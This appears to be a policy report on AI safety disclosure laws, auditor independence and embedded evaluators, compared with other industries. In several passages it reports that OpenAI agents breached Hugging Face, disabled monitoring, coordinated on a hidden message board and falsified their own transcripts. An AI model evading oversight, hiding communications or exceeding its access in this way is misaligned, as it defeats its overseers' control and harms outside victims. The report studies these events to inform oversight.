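The public first heard of the July attack because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and was willing to talk about it. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff, but it still needed OpenAI to identify the model. A small business or a school might never have realised that an AI agent had been in its systems. Journalists and outside researchers found further cases, but they too depend on traces that agents leave outside the developer's network.

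OpenAI disclosed its own role although SB 53 did not require it to. It was under some pressure to do so, because the FBI already had Hugging Face's report and OpenAI's silence would have looked much worse if investigators had traced the attack to the company first. Anthropic announced its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that the public attention encouraged other companies to look for incidents or to admit them.

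The best example of voluntary disclosure is OpenAI's report that its agents could switch off monitoring. This happened inside the company, so no victim could have discovered it. The report may also be more useful to other developers than another account of a hacked website. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have kept the problem quiet.

Legal compulsion revealed many more losses of control, but in less detail. After the state investigated, the known number rose from 27 to more than 80. The public still does not know what happened in most of the additional cases, and if the state's account is right, neither does the attorney general. The public learned nothing about the Hugging Face attack through SB 53's reporting rule.

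The lawsuit may also discourage voluntary disclosure. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own reports for his complaint, including its findings about the agents that could disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may decide it is safer to publish less, at least about incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. If the law required every developer to report such incidents, staying silent would also be legally risky, and a company that reported one would tell the state no more than its competitors had to.

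## What have voluntary programmes and disclosure laws achieved in other industries?

California's SB 53 has applied for about a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, so nobody can tell whether they make AI companies safer. Voluntary codes and disclosure laws have much longer records in other industries. Researchers have studied them for chemical plants, mines, restaurants and hospitals, usually by comparing companies covered by a scheme with companies outside it.

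### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

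Responsible Care worked much like today's AI safety frameworks. It had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required continuing cuts in waste without specifying their size, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other.

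King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution. The study followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

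At the start, members polluted more than similar non-members, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to disguise a poor record (adverse selection) and that some adopted the codes on paper without making the effort (moral hazard). In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds the problem of free riding, since the whole industry suffers much of the harm when one company behaves badly.

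The evidence that members did worse is not strong. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although few companies joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would have made their emissions look higher by comparison. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care led members to cut emissions any faster, but it does not show that the programme increased pollution.

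The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited its members' falling emissions as proof that the programme worked. Only the comparison with non-members shows that this would have been misleading. AI companies' promises need to be assessed in the same way, by comparing companies that made them with companies that did not.

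The programme later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Why nuclear operators had more reason to comply

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who are hard to mislead because they know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO grades the plant and tells the company's chief executive the result. Other chief executives in the industry learn who has done badly, but the public doesn't see the reports.

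A bad grade also costs an operator money, because the mutual company that insures the plants takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The operators own this company together, so each helps to pay for the others' accidents and has a financial reason to want the others' plants inspected properly.

INPO also has the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox report that it has twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspected the plant each time and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored its peers risked an inspection by the commission, which could close its plant.

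Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a case study with no comparison group, because all American nuclear operators belong to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become somewhat safer without INPO.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and all of them would suffer if one caused a disaster. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run its plant safely. An AI developer that taught a rival its safety methods might help that rival release its next model sooner. The Frontier Model Forum does not send inspectors to its members or grade them.

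### Figures that factories report about themselves

King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because a law required factories to disclose their emissions. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The rule does not limit how much the factory may emit.

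Emissions fell by nearly half after the inventory began, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the inventory caused. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production. The inventory probably added to that pressure by letting journalists and neighbours name the worst polluters. However, it covered the whole industry at once, so there is no similar group of large factories outside it for comparison, and there are no equivalent figures from before 1987.

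Factories also report their own figures, and they may estimate emissions instead of measuring them. Suppose a factory uses a million pounds of a solvent each year and assumes that 2 per cent evaporates, so it reports emissions of 20,000 pounds. If its engineers later decide that 1 per cent is a better assumption, its reported emissions halve even though it emits as much as before. An AI developer could similarly report that a model is less dangerous because its testers tried less hard to draw out its capabilities.

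The inventory still has an advantage over system cards, because every factory reports the same chemicals in the same units every year. That consistency let two professors check an entire industry's claims about itself without any company's permission.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already public, but the rule put them in front of investors.

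*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. It found that the requirement reduced injuries and inspectors' citations for safety violations, but also reduced labour productivity. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggest that investors had become more aware of safety problems.

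The fall in citations is stronger evidence of safer mines than the fall in injuries, because government inspectors issue the citations, while companies report their own injuries and might simply have reported fewer. The loss of productivity also suggests that the mines changed how they worked, at some cost to their owners.

The main weakness of this evidence is that companies with public investors differ from other mine owners. In April 2010, a few months before the rule became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner was publicly traded, so the disaster may have alarmed investors in similar companies more than it alarmed private owners. Some of the improvement could therefore have happened without the rule.

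For AI, the study suggests that where a company discloses something matters, as well as whether it does. A publicly traded developer could report incidents in which it lost control of an AI system alongside its revenue, where fund managers would see them. But AI developers receive nothing like a mine inspector's citations, so the figures would depend on the company's own count.

### Grades in restaurant windows

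In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, Los Angeles County gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade after its next hygiene inspection. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and elsewhere owners could choose whether to display it.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5 per cent more with an A than with a B. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by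 20 per cent.

Restaurant hygiene grading became one of the best-known successes of mandatory disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. It found that a salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, had struck southern California in the mid-1990s and was already fading when grading began.

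Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles (from 20.0 to 16.1) and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County (from 20.3 to 12.0), which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, which they had not, and it showed an equally large benefit.

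Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that the effect disappears if the analysis starts just two years earlier. The critics have the better case, because hygiene improvements spreading from Los Angeles cannot explain a decline that began before the county had any grades.

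Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think diners used the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, similarly found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. But customers can respond to grades even when the grades are uninformative. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

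AI companies could also win customers by improving their published scores without reducing harm. To find out whether a disclosure law works, researchers need to measure the harm itself, starting several years before the law takes effect.

### How surgeons' report cards harmed very ill patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that are missing from the state's data. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by turning away patients with those risks.

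If a hospital stops operating on very ill patients, any extra deaths that result might go unnoticed because its published death rate can still fall. Suppose, for example, that a hospital operates on 800 healthier patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 200 very ill ones, of whom 10 per cent die. In total, 36 die, a death rate of 3.6 per cent. If the hospital stops operating on the very ill, its published rate falls to 2 per cent. But if 20 per cent of the very ill die without surgery, deaths among the same 1,000 people rise from 36 to 56.

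Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following everyone who might have needed the operation. They used records of almost 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Surgeons could not choose who entered this group, because a heart attack usually puts a patient in hospital whatever surgeons prefer.

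After the report cards appeared, patients who had bypasses in the two states were less ill beforehand than earlier bypass patients had been, relative to patients elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, but all the extra operations went to the less ill patients.

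Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not significant in another. Hospital spending rose for both sicker and healthier patients.

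One benefit of the report cards was that more very ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured at most the first four years, and that the long-run effects could be positive if poor surgeons improved or left. But they concluded that the cards did more harm than good over the period they studied.

A similar problem could arise if a law ranked AI developers by how often their models answer dangerous questions about biology. The easiest way for a developer to improve its ranking would be to make its model refuse almost all questions about viruses, including those from doctors and vaccine researchers. A developer might also avoid a bad ranking by keeping its most capable model for internal use.

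### Does anyone read what companies disclose?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure more generally, and in 2011 called it a "spectacular failure" (quoted in Ho and colleagues). They argue that disclosure works only if people notice a document, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people stop well before the last step because they encounter too many disclosures to read them all, and the decisions that most need explaining, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment, are too complicated for a form to explain. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and few people oppose them.

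The usual answer to disclosures that people don't read or understand is to simplify them. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who are critics of mandatory disclosure, once described the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an "emblem of simplification". A letter in a restaurant window is easy to understand, but no single letter could usefully describe the risks of a frontier model. If the law relied on ordinary chatbot users to read system cards before typing a question, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism would almost certainly be right.

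System cards can be useful even if hardly any customers read them. A few expert readers can warn everyone else, as long as journalists, customers or regulators listen to them. King and Lenox used data on millions of pounds of reported chemicals to test whether an industry had kept its promises. Investors appear to have responded to mine-safety records in financial reports, where most miners' families would never look for them. In AI, critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found the company's admission about its safeguards on page 29 of a safety report.

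Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument still partly applies to experts. A specialist can read a long report but cannot make up for details the developer left out. Experts can also have too much to read, so a lawmaker who wants them to find the important facts should ask for fewer documents in a common format.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. They reported the incident to their company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

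The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report a mistake or a danger in confidence. They send the report to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts.

The FAA generally does not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation if she reported it to NASA within ten days and had no recent violations. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Reporting is voluntary, but the protection is attractive only because the FAA punishes other pilots who break the rules.

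Nobody can say how many crashes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented. It covers the whole country, so there is no group of pilots without it to compare against. The number of reports doesn't show how often things go wrong, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots trust NASA more. The best argument for the system is that it collects warnings that people would otherwise have a strong reason to hide.

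A confidential reporting scheme would suit AI incidents that hurt nobody, such as OpenAI's discovery that its agents could switch off monitoring. A neutral body could collect reports from every developer, remove the names and warn the others.

Confidential reporting would be harder in frontier AI than in aviation. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. A developer may also save months by testing a model without proper isolation, whereas a pilot rarely makes money from a mistake. Protection should therefore not extend to a company that knowingly took a shortcut, and it should not replace the duty to report serious harm.

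### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Four conditions help to explain why some of these schemes worked better than others.

| Scheme | Comparable measures | Users able to act | Checks on truth | Sanction in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | No; companies set their own targets | Few; outsiders could not easily tell good members from bad | None required | Expulsion, never used |
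| INPO | Yes, common grades | Chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Inspectors from other plants | Higher premiums; closure by the regulator |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, pounds of each chemical | Neighbours, journalists and investors | Limited; factories supply the figures | Fines for failing to report |
| Mine-safety records | Yes, citations and injuries | Investors | Government inspectors | Fines and orders to stop work |
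| Restaurant grades | Partly; inspectors differ | Diners | Government inspectors | Closure |
| Surgeons' report cards | Partly; the data miss some signs of illness | Patients, doctors and insurers | State collection of clinical data | Loss of reputation and patients |
| Aviation reports | Not needed for warnings | Airlines and the FAA | NASA's analysts | FAA penalties |

Frontier AI has few measures that can be compared across developers. Developers choose their own thresholds and many of their own tests. Mining companies can count injuries every year, but the worst potential harms from AI, such as pandemics, are too rare to track this way. The closest substitutes are events that come before a disaster, such as sandbox escapes or successful attacks on a safeguard, but all developers would have to define and count them in the same way.

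Some readers of a developer's disclosures can act on them. A bank can choose another model, an investor can sell shares, and the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model. People who have no dealings with the developer depend on these readers to act.

The Commission can fall back on serious fines, whereas the fines in the American state laws are small for a large developer. An industry body modelled on INPO would probably need the backing of a regulator as strong as the Commission, and its members would have to believe that it would report them to that regulator.

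Checks on whether frontier developers' disclosures are true are the least developed. Mines and restaurants have had government inspectors for decades, but no American state routinely inspects a frontier developer. The audits in Illinois have not started, and the Commission's power to evaluate models is only months old.

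## Who can check what a developer says?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't assign anyone to check whether they do. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, and may therefore reach only fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds that the law neither requires audits nor creates a dedicated regulator. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent third parties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

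### What an outside check requires

Suppose company A from the earlier example, which promised to release its model only if a classifier stopped 99 per cent of attacks, announces that the classifier has passed. An outsider who wants to check this needs a claim precise enough to be proved false, and company A's 99 per cent figure meets that standard. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to build whole assessments around such claims, with developers stating them and evaluators trying to verify or falsify them.

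The outsider also needs access, and what she can learn depends on the kind she gets. With the public model, she can attack the classifier, and with a version without safeguards, she can see how dangerous the blocked answers are. Neither version shows how the company ran its own test, so she needs the internal records, including any attacks the company left out of its count. Interviews with staff may reveal things nobody wrote down, for example that the team stopped trying one kind of attack because it kept succeeding.

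Anyone who checks a developer's claims must be competent, because even a weak safeguard can withstand an unskilled attacker. They must also be independent enough to lose nothing by reporting a failure, and they need the right to publish their findings, or at least to tell someone who can act on them.

Outside evaluators have often had only some of these things. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims. This was far more than customers get, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR would have written something different without that requirement.

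Testing the final model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

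### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, got much deeper access when they investigated that attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board that the agents had secretly shared. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

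OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, which was whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not pursue either matter.

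They could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI gave them a larger, overlapping set of 1,196.

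To check how complete the larger set of transcripts was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors could use the same method elsewhere, because a company that withholds some records has to make every related set match to hide the gap. But the method would miss anything absent from both sets of records, and here both came from OpenAI.

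Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

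OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR was allowed to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, and it stated that OpenAI had not, except where noted. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

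METR did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that this affected some of its judgements in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. He wanted developers to give outside investigators the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

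The commenter is right that OpenAI had the power. But OpenAI let METR publish that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify their own transcripts, so its control did not make the report bland. A developer that disliked a finding more might act differently, and we cannot tell from one investigation how often that would happen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Each developer currently decides whether to do so.

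### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

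About half of the plants carried on as before. The others had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the change seems to come from better incentives rather than better people.

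The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could order a plant to close. More truthful audits might have changed much less if nobody could have acted on them.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did. The fee cannot depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Suppose that contract is worth $3 million and an unfavourable report would lose it. Suppose also that a second team rechecks one audit in five, and that an auditor caught in a false report loses $10 million of future business. The expected cost of a false report is then:

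0.2 × $10 million = $2 million.

An auditor gains by filing a false report if the expected penalty is less than the $3 million contract that the report would help win. Rechecking half of the audits would raise the expected penalty to $5 million, more than the contract is worth. If the state instead assigned next year's auditor at random, a favorable report would not help an auditor win the contract, so occasional rechecks could be enough, at lower cost.

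Assigning auditors at random requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model properly. Choosing at random among even three would still make an auditor's next contract depend less on writing a favourable report. The state would first have to exclude any organisation with a large commercial interest in the developer.

A central pool to pay auditors would be easier to set up. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and a similar levy could fund the pool.

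Some AI claims are easy to recheck, such as a score on the 48 virology questions from the earlier example, as long as the developer has saved a copy of the same model. An auditor's judgement that a company's internal controls are adequate would be much harder to recheck, because AI has no equivalent of the limit on particulates. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told a December 2026 panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state was considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

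The experiment introduced its main changes together, so it cannot show how well any one of them would work alone. It gives little support for a scheme whose only change is to ban fees that depend on the result.

### California's new audit laws

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

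SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it does not have to publish what it found at a particular company.

Under an earlier version of the bill, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the person suing could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This is safer for victims, since a lenient auditor could otherwise have sold its clients some protection from lawsuits, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission and minimum standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed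 those two changes but still considered the scheme premature.

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises a version of the bill that barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and restricted the disclosure of confidential information. The employment rule does not address auditors' hope of future contracts, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious problem.

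### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access within the company similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord, signed later that month, included a looser promise to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have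 no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but a consultant who reports a serious failure may still damage a partnership that colleagues want to keep.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

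The fourth, Apollo, will send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

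Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from interviews. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

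In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the wording, because an employee would not normally need the company's permission to choose which colleagues to talk to. The terms are still better than those of METR's June evaluation, since Apollo can report what it could not check.

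Government testing institutes avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and that outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it largely decides what to include. Both institutes rely on developers to grant access, whereas the European Commission can now demand it.

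| Scheme | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees the result | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The company, from organisations that the state designates | The company, at market rates | The company; the law requires no publication | No; criteria are due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | The company, from a state register | Usually the company | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit | Signed in September 2026 |
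| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits were expected to use their own funds | The public, for METR's assessments | Yes, with METR, by 15 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | METR's policy is to take no fee | The public, after any redactions; mainly OpenAI for Goodfire's work | Agreements announced in November 2026 |
| American and British government institutes | The developer decides whether to give access | Taxpayers | The developer and the government; the public sees some findings | Yes |

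In every row, the developer can choose who checks it or refuse the check. METR is funded independently of the developers but relies on them for access. Either a legal right of access or a rule against developers replacing an evaluator after an unfavourable report would fix this.

### Employees who know more than the evaluators

An evaluator who stays for four months will often depend on employees to show them where to look. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who reveal a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

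But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

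The narrow definition protects the people most likely to understand a dangerous test result, and it may reassure companies that worry about leaks. But other people may notice a problem first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through an ordinary internal store of software packages. An engineer who maintained that store might have seen their messages, but safety would probably not have been part of her job. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, but it might not if she reported something dangerous but legal.

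SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an outside evaluator. This gap matters more now that evaluators work in the same offices as employees. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

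Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct, but the dismissals could make other employees more cautious either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A law could reduce that fear by covering everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and protecting good-faith disclosures to approved evaluators who must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Researchers without an invitation

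Independent researchers can test a public model without waiting for the developer to choose them, but they take a legal risk. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. A researcher who shows that a safety classifier fails could lose her account, and she may fear a lawsuit even if she would probably win it.

According to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, the California report behind SB 53 recommended a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who carry out such evaluations if they follow certain rules. SB 53 does not include this protection. A developer can promise not to sue, but it can also withdraw the promise or limit it to researchers it likes.

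A statutory safe harbour could require researchers to avoid harming users, keep dangerous answers private, and give the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. In return, the developer could not sue them or close their accounts for doing the research. The conditions would have to be strict enough that an attacker could not escape punishment by claiming to be a researcher. Even a good safe harbour would cover only models that the public can use. Researchers could show that company A's classifier fails after release, but they could not have tested the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

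## Is disclosure enough, or should governments set safety standards?

Governor Newsom mainly chose disclosure over safety standards when he signed SB 53 in September 2025. By November 2026 he was calling for mandatory standards, and members of Congress were working on bills that combine disclosure with standards.

### Four positions

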